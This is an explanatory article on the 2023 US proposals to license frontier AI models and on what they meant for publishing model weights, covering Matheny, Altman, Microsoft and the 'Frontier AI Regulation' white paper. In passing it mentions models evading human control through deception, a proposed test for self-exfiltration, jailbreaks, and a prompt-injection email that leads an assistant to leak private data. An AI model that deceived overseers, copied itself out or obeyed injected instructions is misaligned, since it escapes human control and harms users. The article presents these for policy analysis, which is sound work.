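# Frontier AI licensing proposals of 2023 and what they meant for releasing model weights

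## Downloadable weights, hosted access and what a license does

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before building or releasing the most capable AI models. Researchers, AI companies and two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed versions of it in the United States in 2023. None became law. The proposals were relevant to an existing dispute in the industry over whether a developer should publish a powerful model for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and let people use it remotely.

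A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are the familiar example. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, defines a frontier model, roughly, as a foundation model capable enough that it might pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any deployed model could yet do such things, but thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

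### Weights and who holds them

Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good outputs. The finished weights are a large file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

A developer can keep that file on its own servers and let people send in prompts through a website or a programming interface (an API). This is hosted access. If the developer adds rules about who may use the model and for what, it becomes structured access. Or the developer can publish the file, which is open-weight release. Many sources from 2023 call this "open source", and they use the term loosely. Anderljung and colleagues apply it to any model that is free to download, even under terms that restrict its uses, and note that computer scientists often mean something stricter. (Those terms are a private license between a developer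 and its users. They have nothing to do with a government license to operate.)

For a regulator, much depends on what the developer can still do after release. A host can monitor how people use the model, since every prompt passes through its machines. It can refuse users for past misuse or for failing an identity check. Know-your-customer rules, like those in banking, would make such checks a legal duty. The host can also patch the model when someone finds a way around its refusals, or withdraw the model altogether.

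A developer that publishes the weights gives up all four. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reviewed the question under a presidential order, concluded in 2024 that such developers can neither revoke access nor moderate use. A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face can remove a file, but anyone with a copy can pass it on. The company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to shut down. A developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and users can remove the original safeguards by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on new data.

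Hosting does not guarantee that safeguards hold, either. Users "jailbreak" hosted models with cleverly worded prompts, and NTIA notes that some have removed safeguards by fine-tuning through an API. Very large open models also tend to run in commercial data centers, so takedown requests are more effective against them than against small ones. Even so, misuse is still harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

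The developer's loss of control also has benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and people whose language the developer neglected can train the model on their own texts. Much of the argument about open weights is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. NTIA compares a proposed release with hosted models, other technology such as search engines, and weights that are already public. The test is sensible but hard to apply, because most of the evidence comes from models already released, so proof that a release was a mistake may arrive only afterward.

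### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the LLaMA leak

Most people first used these models through hosted access. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and did not release the weights of either. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted at the time that ChatGPT and the older GPT-3 were available only through an interface, which let OpenAI control applications and filter out violent or sexual content.

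Meta tried something in between with LLaMA, a family of language models it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (here, a parameter is one weight). According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Those it approved got the weights themselves, under a noncommercial license. Meta said the restrictions were partly to prevent misuse.

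Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA held for about a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan on 3 March, and copies spread by torrent. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users then put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. One person ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single data-center chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. Another user, Alfredo Ortega, turned that version into a chatbot, which people prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, which, if true, means Meta's vetting had a flaw separate from the leak.

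Fortune (2023) repeated a description of the leak as the first of a major technology company's proprietary model, and reported that Meta would continue open research anyway. Meta's spokesperson conceded that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was in "the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Hawley and Blumenthal also raised the leak in a June letter to Meta, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

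The leak was fairly weak evidence that the model was dangerous. The near-term worries in CyberScoop were spam and disinformation, and its reporter thought that fine-tuning the model for worse purposes would take a fair amount of skill. The leak was much stronger evidence that a model's distribution is hard to control, since Meta had wanted to limit it and could not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the following Monday that policy discussions were drifting toward controlling the spread of models and of the computers that train them.

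### Permission, registration and penalties

A government that wants such control can step in at several points. The mildest approach leaves companies free to act and punishes those that break the rules. Financial regulation works partly this way, with US and European authorities penalizing insider trading once they find it and publishing the offenders' names. For AI, an agency could fine a developer that released a model without the required safety tests. Anderljung and colleagues see value in this approach but point out that it comes after the fact. A fine also cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied.

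Registration comes earlier and requires less, since the developer must tell the government about a model but need not wait for approval. The US Federal Select Agent Program is a partial example. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous biological agents and toxins to register, and the government keeps a database of who has what. But it also imposes handling rules, security checks on people and inspections, which is why Anderljung and colleagues treat it as a precedent for approval during development.

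A deployment license is permission to release a model. The idea is based on pharmaceutical regulation, under which a company may develop a drug but may not sell it until it has been properly tested. Likewise, an AI developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards before making a new frontier model widely available, and would have to keep meeting them to retain the license.

A development license applies before there is a finished product. In the United States, anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under restrictions, because the research itself can hurt people. An AI developer would similarly need permission to train a model, with conditions such as adequate protection against theft. The case for this is that a model can do harm before its official release, since thieves can steal the weights and the developer's own staff may be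 using the model for months. Either kind of license could cover the company or a particular activity.

LLaMA shows why it matters when a license applies. Meta planned a limited release to approved researchers, so a license for wide deployment alone might never have been required. Security conditions on development would at least have covered the period before Meta shared any copies.

The drug analogy is also hard to apply to weights. When a drug regulator revokes an approval, sales stop. If an AI regulator revoked a deployment license for a hosted model, the host could switch the model off. If the weights had been published, the regulator could punish the developer, but existing copies would keep working. A revocable license therefore suits hosted access better than open weights, even if its text never mentions weights.

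### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Licensing frontier models also requires a way to identify them. The obvious candidate is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous abilities and require a license for any model that has one of them.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that there was no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. Some skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, had appeared suddenly as models grew, though critics argue that the suddenness is largely a product of how researchers score the tests. Testing the finished model helps, but tests cannot cover every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, telling a model to think step by step made it better at solving problems.

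A compute threshold avoids this by counting arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication, and the count runs over the whole of training. For the standard kind of language model there is a handy approximation, which the European Commission (2025) includes in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The formula has a factor of 6 because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model produces its output and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. The Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For newer designs that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

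The figure of 10^26 FLOP recurs in American proposals. Anderljung and colleagues offered it as an example and estimated that the computing alone would cost close to $100 million or more. The same arithmetic puts the largest LLaMA model at well under a hundredth of that. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 as the threshold for a reporting duty, and the EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the European threshold is in force and the American order has been revoked.

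*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the advantages of training compute as a measure. Compute is easy to calculate, and developers know the approximate figure before training starts because they plan their computing budgets carefully. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Because large-scale computing is so expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small companies and academics.

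Compute is nevertheless a crude proxy for danger, as the same authors say. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is loose and shifts over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, so steadily stronger models fall below any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning typically uses only about 1% as much compute as the original run.

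This last weakness has grown since 2023. Developers now get much of a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and the training total does not include that compute. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons at length. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also finds that the link between compute in the main training run and capability has weakened. It still recommends a compute threshold for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

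Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, then capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. This order also suits licensing. A development license has to be based mainly on compute, or something else the developer knows in advance, because there is no model to test yet, while a deployment license can be decided after testing.

Open weights complicate even this arrangement. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a developer could publish a model that falls below the compute threshold, and someone else could download it and train it further until the total crossed the threshold. The original developer would have needed no license and would have no way to stop the person who continued the training.

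## The first proposals, March to May 2023: RAND, OpenAI and Microsoft

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, warned about open weights before he proposed licensing. RAND is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and Matheny had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House. On 8 March 2023, five days after someone posted LLaMA's download link on 4chan, he testified at a Senate hearing on the risks of AI. Senator Blumenthal asked about algorithms that push content at children. According to the official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny answered that the potential for misuse was a reason to consider regulation and to be "especially cautious about open sourcing large language models". Blumenthal replied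 that his child-safety bill aimed at greater transparency, and that open sourcing was one way to get it.

Matheny and Blumenthal were probably talking about different things. Matheny meant releasing a model that other people could misuse, while Blumenthal seems to have meant letting the public see how a company's algorithm works. Neither mentioned a license. Matheny's written statement for the hearing, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), listed eight actions for government. The closest to licensing were to consider a regulatory framework and to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for.

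### Matheny's license, April 2023

Six weeks later, on 19 April, Matheny called for a licensing requirement before the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on military cybersecurity (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's chair, asked what Congress should do about AI, given what it had failed to do when the internet arrived.

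Matheny warned that large models might help people develop cyber and biological weapons or run disinformation campaigns at scale, and that others could steal and misuse what Americans had built for benign purposes. He therefore wanted a licensing regime to cover the models that companies were building, the compute they used, and the trained models that some developers were open sourcing. "I think we need to prevent that," he said of the open sourcing. He argued that the government should be able to rule that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors", and that it should demand guarantees of security before anyone deployed them.

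Under Matheny's proposal, a model's size and capability together would determine whether it needed a license, and the license would require security and a limit on sharing. Matheny did not name an agency or specify who would hold the license. His list runs from the compute used in training to the distribution of the finished model, so carrying it out would probably have required both a development license and a deployment license. At the end of the hearing, he compared current models to co-pilots in training, which should get "a pilot's license" once people could be confident in them. That sounds more like a test of each finished model than a permit for a company.

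In *Artificial Intelligence*, his prepared statement for the April hearing, Matheny (2023) also proposed registration, a milder measure than licensing. Companies would report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models to the government. He did give example thresholds for this measure: clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. The legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense.

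A bit operation is smaller than a FLOP, because a FLOP works on numbers that are typically 16 or 32 bits long. Matheny gave no conversion, but if one FLOP on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, his figure is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues offered as an example later that year. LLaMA, whose leak had made open weights a topic in Washington, would not have needed reporting. Even its largest model, with 65 billion parameters, used far less compute and would have fallen below both of Matheny's thresholds.

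Matheny's written statement also proposed know-your-customer rules, which the Defense Department would impose through its contracts. A cloud company that sold to the department would have to screen all its customers, military or not, before they trained large models. AI developers with defense contracts would also have to screen their customers and protect their models against theft. None of this needed a new law or agency, which may be why it was much more specific than the licensing proposal.

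Matheny was most direct about open weights when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what regulation could do to limit the harm. He again suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report on large models, and he added "preventing open sourcing of models that could be used by adversaries maliciously", which his prepared statement had not proposed. He did not explain how a law about industrial production would support a ban on publishing model weights.

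Gorrell (2023), in *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, a report for the news site Pirate Wires, took Matheny to be asking the government to "essentially ban" open-source development of large language models. That is about right for models above his proposed threshold, but it goes too far for smaller ones, which his proposal did not cover. He wanted to keep dangerous models away from adversaries, and a license that let its holder publish the weights would have defeated that aim. His proposal might still have allowed restricted sharing, since he objected to models being "freely" shared. A developer could perhaps have sent weights to vetted researchers, as Meta had tried to do, although Meta's arrangement had lasted about a week.

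Another witness, Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the defense technology company Shift5, doubted how long such control could last. He thought guarding models was worth trying but called it "a time advantage", because knowledge of an algorithm gets out once researchers publish papers and theses on it. He thought the United States could keep control of its data for longer. Lospinoso was talking mostly about knowledge of how to build a model, though. Rivals who have read the papers still need chips and money to train one, an expense they avoid if the weights are published.

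Licensing was also a less drastic alternative to pausing AI development. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk, calling for a six-month pause in the development of AI systems. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) contrasted Matheny's call for licensing with the letter. Matheny thought an international pause would be nearly impossible to verify. He said the best argument for one was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries could not steal their models.

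### Altman's agency, 16 May

The idea of licensing reached a much larger audience on 16 May, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. Altman asked for regulation of his own company, a request senators were not used to hearing from technology executives.

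Altman's written proposal differed from his spoken one. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The "or" allowed for registration alone, so Altman had not committed himself in writing to a system in which the government could refuse permission.

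He was firmer in the hearing room. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they could. Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He would then write safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. One such test was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and move its own weights off the developer's machines. Finally, he asked for independent audits. Gorrell reports in *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* that Altman agreed when Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, suggested an agency that issues licenses and takes them away.

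The tests and audits resembled what OpenAI was already doing. Altman wrote that the company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release. Outside experts had probed it for problems, including information about weapons, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had done a preliminary evaluation of whether it could act autonomously. Altman's written plan would require companies to do similar internal and external testing before release and publish the results. Experts and organizations from outside the government would help keep the standards up to date.

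Altman told the senators that a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to list the capabilities that would make a model subject to licensing, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. But he also wanted the license to cover development, so a developer might train a model and only then discover that it had needed a license.

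Altman said the license was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. GPT-4 and LLaMA would therefore not have needed a license. He also said he did not want to stop the open-source community, individual researchers or new startups from working on less capable models. Gorrell's report of the hearing described a license that would ideally apply to larger companies like Google and OpenAI but not to smaller, open-source ones.

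Altman's proposed rule depended only on a model's capability, which that summary conflates with the size of the company and whether the weights are public. A startup with a sufficiently powerful model would need a license, and so would Meta if it planned to release the weights of one. Open-source developers were exempt because Altman expected their models to be weaker, and they would lose the exemption if their models caught up.

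OpenAI made the same distinction later in May in its post "Governance of superintelligence". The post proposed something like an international inspection agency for systems far more capable than GPT-4. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a high capability threshold without licenses or audits. OpenAI did not explain what an open-source project should do if it crossed the threshold.

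Altman wrote that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside the company and Microsoft, its main partner, and gave everyone else access through an API. It did this partly to protect its intellectual property. He also wrote that hosting the models allowed OpenAI to watch for misuse and act on it. But he described this as company practice and did not ask Congress to require it of others.

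The word "release" in his proposal doesn't settle the matter either. Altman used it for ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps, so a license for "release" would cover launching a hosted product as much as publishing weights. An open-weight developer could meet his written conditions, which were testing and published evaluations. His spoken proposal would be harder to apply because it called for an agency that could take a license away, and the agency couldn't then shut down copies of the weights that others had already downloaded. The self-exfiltration test also fits open weights poorly, since it is meant to catch a model that could escape its developer's control, and a developer that publishes the weights has already given up that control.

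Blumenthal was impressed, telling reporters that "Sam Altman is night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which quotes him, says the licensing proposal "isn't ready for prime time". Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, were more sympathetic but found large gaps. In comments published the next day (CNAS, 2023), they pointed out that the hearing had left open what would trigger a license, and who would be liable if a developer open-sourced a model and somebody else fine-tuned it. Altman later moved away from the idea, telling senators in May 2025 that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

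### Marcus and Montgomery at the same hearing

The two other witnesses were Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. SecurityWeek reported that Marcus was among the experts who had called for the six-month pause.

In reply to Kennedy's question, Marcus asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. He also wanted a nimble agency to monitor AI systems after release, "with authority to call things back", and public money for research on making AI safe and trustworthy. His review amounts to a deployment license. Unlike Altman's, it would be triggered by the scale of deployment, so a model of modest ability might need a review if enough people were going to use it. Marcus's answer did not address model weights, and a recall, like a revoked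 license, would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Montgomery argued instead for regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest, rather than the technology itself. Under such rules, a bank that used a model to decide on loans would have the same duties whether it paid for hosted access or ran downloaded weights on its own machines. The model's developer would not need permission to publish it.

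The disagreement with Altman is mainly about who is likely to cause the harm. Rules about uses work well for banks, hospitals and employers, which regulators can find and which generally try to obey the law. They do much less to stop a person who downloads a model to write malware, because that person is already breaking the law and may be hard to identify. Altman's license would apply before anyone knows how people will use the model. But everyone who builds a sufficiently capable model would need permission, including those whose users would have done nothing wrong.

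The law firm Akin Gump (2023) wrote in a summary on the day of the hearing that witnesses advocated a regime of licensing and transparency requirements. That describes Altman's position accurately and Marcus's roughly, but it omits Montgomery's objection and her approach, which was the least restrictive of open weights at the hearing.

### Microsoft's two licenses

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that also supplied the computing power for its models, published the most detailed of the three plans on 25 May. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) endorsed Altman's call for licensing and for a new agency to run it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presented the plan the same day and said that, like so much else in life, "AI will require a license" (GeekWire, *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*).

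Smith divided the AI industry into layers and proposed different rules for each. The top layer is applications, such as a chatbot or a program that screens loan applicants. Smith thought existing law would mostly suffice there. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race, even if it uses a model to do so. Below the applications are the models, and below those are the data centers where companies train and run them. Smith wanted new licenses for models and data centers.

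The model license would apply to "highly capable" foundation models. Smith thought compute was a workable measure but would not last as algorithms improved. He thought a list of capabilities relevant to safety and security would last longer but take more work to draw up. He proposed starting with a compute threshold, for which he gave no figure, and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order".

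It is unclear whether GPT-4 would have needed a license. Smith used GPT-4 to illustrate the new class of highly capable models, but he also wrote that the aim was not to regulate existing models. Either way, his threshold seems to have been lower than Altman's, which was for systems well beyond GPT-4.

A developer would need a license to develop or deploy such a model. Smith suggested these conditions:

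- The developer notifies the regulator before a large training run.
- It carries out a comprehensive risk assessment, looking for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities.
- Internal and external experts test the model extensively before release, and there are several checkpoints along the way.
- The level of risk determines how the developer may deploy the model.
- Monitoring continues after release, to confirm that the safeguards work and that the model remains under human control.

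Requiring developers to notify a regulator of a training run is only registration if they may then proceed without approval. Smith did not say whether the regulator could stop the run, but he described the conditions as requirements for a license to develop or deploy, so presumably it could. Separately, he supported a publicly accessible national registry of high-risk AI systems.

The data-center license was Microsoft's main addition to the debate. Smith argued that a regulator could not enforce the model license effectively without also licensing the operators of the data centers where developers test or deploy these models. Advanced models need large numbers of specialized chips, which few places have, so data centers are a good point of control. To qualify, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export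 controls. It would then have to keep protecting the models from attack and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.

Operators of data centers that run AI for critical infrastructure, such as the power grid or the water supply, would also need to be able to intervene if the application's own controls failed. Smith called these controls "safety brakes" and compared them to the emergency brakes on elevators and school buses.

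Smith also expanded banking's know-your-customer rules into three duties, called KY3C. The developer of a powerful model would have to know the cloud on which it runs. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer, whether the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator, would have to know who is using the model. The public should also be able to recognize AI-generated content through labels on video and audio. Smith also suggested that data centers report any use of compute large enough to be a major training run, so that the regulator could check for a license.

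### Where a licensed Microsoft-style model could run

Smith came very close to proposing that every licensed model stay in a licensed data center, which would make it unlawful for a developer to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. For powerful models, a chart of the proposed rules lists safety and security requirements before release, then a step to "license deployment for permitted uses in a licensed AI data center", followed by monitoring.

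He wanted operators to deploy AI systems that control critical infrastructure "only in licensed AI infrastructure", but he did not write that a licensed model may run only there. A lawyer for an open-weight developer could argue that the stricter rule might have been meant for AI that controls infrastructure such as power grids, and that the chart was simplified.

That reading is hard to defend given the rest of the plan. If anyone can download a model, its developer cannot know which cloud it runs on, hold users to permitted uses, or monitor it. Smith also remarked that it was "currently trivial to move model weights across borders", and he described access to them as access to the "crown jewels". Later, discussing transparency, he gave weights as an example of something "where many experts believe that secrecy will be essential for security". A developer of a highly capable model could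 hardly have published the weights and kept its license, even though the licensing proposals do not ban open-weight release or mention open source.

The plan would still have allowed some transfer of weights. Smith wanted developers to have a choice of several licensed data centers, and a developer could build its own if it met the standards. He also wrote that operators of critical infrastructure might qualify for licenses themselves. So a developer might have been able to give its weights to another licensed operator, much as OpenAI shared its weights with Microsoft. An electric utility with a licensed facility could perhaps have run a powerful model without sending its data to the developer, which is one of the usual reasons for wanting open weights. A university laboratory without such a facility could not have done so.

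Smith assumed that running an advanced model takes a data center with many powerful chips. This was true of GPT-4 but not of the smaller LLaMA models, one of which Simon Willison had already run on a MacBook. A license for data-center operators would not have covered him. For a highly capable model small enough to run on a personal computer, the regulator would have had to rely on the model license alone, and to act before the developer released the weights.

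Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the result. GPT-4 ran on its Azure cloud, and the company already had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. GeekWire cited that number when it noted that licensing could protect established companies from competition. Even so, by 10 July Axios (2023) reported that licensing was "gaining steam in Congress", although smaller companies and researchers feared that they could not afford to comply.

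## The academic proposals: Frontier AI Regulation and related papers

The licensing proposals of spring 2023 had little detail. Altman gave the Senate a few sentences on tests for dangerous capabilities, and Smith listed conditions without explaining how a regulator would judge them. "Frontier AI Regulation", which Anderljung and colleagues published on 6 July, explains much more fully what a regulator might check, at what stage, and what should follow from the result. It also discusses weights more than Altman or Smith did, and it is more cautious about licensing, which it treats as one option among several.

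Six people led the work: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford; Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind; the economist Anton Korinek; Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI; and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The other 18 authors included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and two people from the law firm Akin Gump. Some wrote or edited the text, while others gave detailed feedback or joined a workshop on a draft. According to a note on the first page, authorship did not mean endorsing every claim or commit anyone's employer.

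The paper is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft wanted, although it overlaps with Altman's and Smith's earlier proposals. Still, staff of three companies that would probably have needed licenses helped design the scheme. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom the authors thanked for feedback, soon published a critical reply.

### Why regulate models as well as their uses

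At the May hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery had argued for regulating particular uses of AI. Anderljung and colleagues agree that rules for particular sectors are valuable but think they would miss some of the worst risks. They give three reasons, which they call the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

Unexpected capabilities can turn up during training, or long after release when somebody connects the finished model to a calculator or a search engine. New faults can turn up late too, as when a user discovered, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. This is a problem for open weights because a developer may publish a model before learning that it should have held it back.

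Deployment safety is a problem because developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow them and send out the user's private data. Developers also often can't tell from a request whether it is harmful. The same copywriting skill can produce a company newsletter or propaganda, so almost any measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use.

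Proliferation is the problem most directly about weights. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A capability can spread because a developer publishes the weights, because someone steals them, or because somebody else builds an equivalent model. The white paper gives five examples:

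| Original model | How the capability spread | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Nvidia published it in February 2019, and investigators found fake social media accounts using its faces later that year | Immediate |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the weights on several websites | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot | Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the output of another OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca | About 3 months |
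| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on a wide range of tests | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | Outside researchers built and published OpenFold, a model with similar abilities | About 2 years |

Anderljung and colleagues caution that these cases may not be typical and that some were harmless or beneficial. The comparison is also loose, because Gopher was a rival company's model rather than a free copy of GPT-3, and later research suggested that Alpaca's method did not match the larger model's abilities. The Stanford team took Alpaca offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions stayed on GitHub.

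Even so, the table shows fairly clearly that published or leaked weights spread within about a week, while rebuilding a capability from scratch took between seven months and two years. Alpaca was quick partly because its makers could start from LLaMA's weights. Hosted access therefore slows the spread of a capability without preventing it, which fits Josh Lospinoso's view that control over models only buys time.

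A license would also need different rules for each route. StyleGAN would have fallen under a rule about release, and LLaMA's leak under rules about security and who could receive copies from Meta. Neither kind of rule would stop a second developer from building an equivalent model, so that developer would need a license too.

### Standards, information and enforcement

The regulatory system in the white paper has three building blocks, and licensing appears only in the last.

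Licensing requires safety standards, since a license certifies that a developer meets them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to write the standards, possibly with a government body coordinating. Governments could later make them binding. In 2023, standards for the most advanced models barely existed, and there was no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

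Regulators would also need information about what developers were doing. They could get it through registration, voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended that regulators collect only what they clearly needed and let few people see it, because hostile actors would want the same information.

The remaining building block is enforcement, which could range from voluntary certification to licensing. Between the two is a supervisory authority with powers to investigate and punish. It could bar a company from the market for serious violations, which "Frontier AI Regulation" compares to US securities regulators' power to bar people from serving as directors of listed companies. Its authors think voluntary measures would probably not be enough for frontier models, but they do not say which agency should be in charge.

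### When a license would be justified

Anderljung and colleagues add power generation and banking to the precedents of drugs and aircraft. In all of these industries, anyone who carries out a risky activity must get permission, report regularly and follow safety rules. In a footnote, they also quote Matheny's call for a licensing regime and cite polls that found majority support for related ideas.

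"Frontier AI Regulation" mainly proposes a deployment license, with a development license as a possible addition. Besides the risks of theft and internal use before release, the paper notes that some models may never be released publicly, because the developer uses them to produce something it can sell, such as intellectual property. A deployment license might never apply to such a model.

To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting a training run. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. A developer that planned to publish its weights could meet all of these conditions, though it would, somewhat oddly, have to protect the weights from theft until it released them.

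"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that either kind of license is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It adds that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks. GPT-4 and LLaMA would therefore have been exempt, as under Altman's proposal. But the authors were cautious about this exemption, so it might not have lasted beyond the next generation of models.

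*Frontier AI Regulation* also warned of the risks of regulating too early. Rules written before anyone understood the technology might be hard to change later and might hinder safety research. Regulators without enough expertise would have to rely on the companies they regulated. The paper therefore recommended that governments start by investing in tests and hiring people who understood AI.

### Four levels of risk

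Under the proposed standards, the developer and outside experts would test a model before release for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. A capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased risk compared with what people could already do without it, an increase known as marginal risk.

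The results would place the model at one of four levels, each with its own rules. Anderljung and colleagues offer the levels as an example of how a regulator might do this, and illustrate them with imaginary systems:

| Result of the assessment | Example system | What the developer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions from frontier AI rules |
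| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesizes scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights | Release it with careful monitoring, and perhaps limits on who may receive the weights |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity | Release it with safeguards such as know-your-customer checks, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some uses and strict monitoring |
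| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pathogen able to cause a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Keep it unreleased, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

To reach the "no severe risk" level, a model would have to be very unlikely to cause severe harm even after people had substantially enhanced it. This is a sensible test for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools. But it is hard to pass, because the developer has to anticipate techniques that nobody has invented yet.

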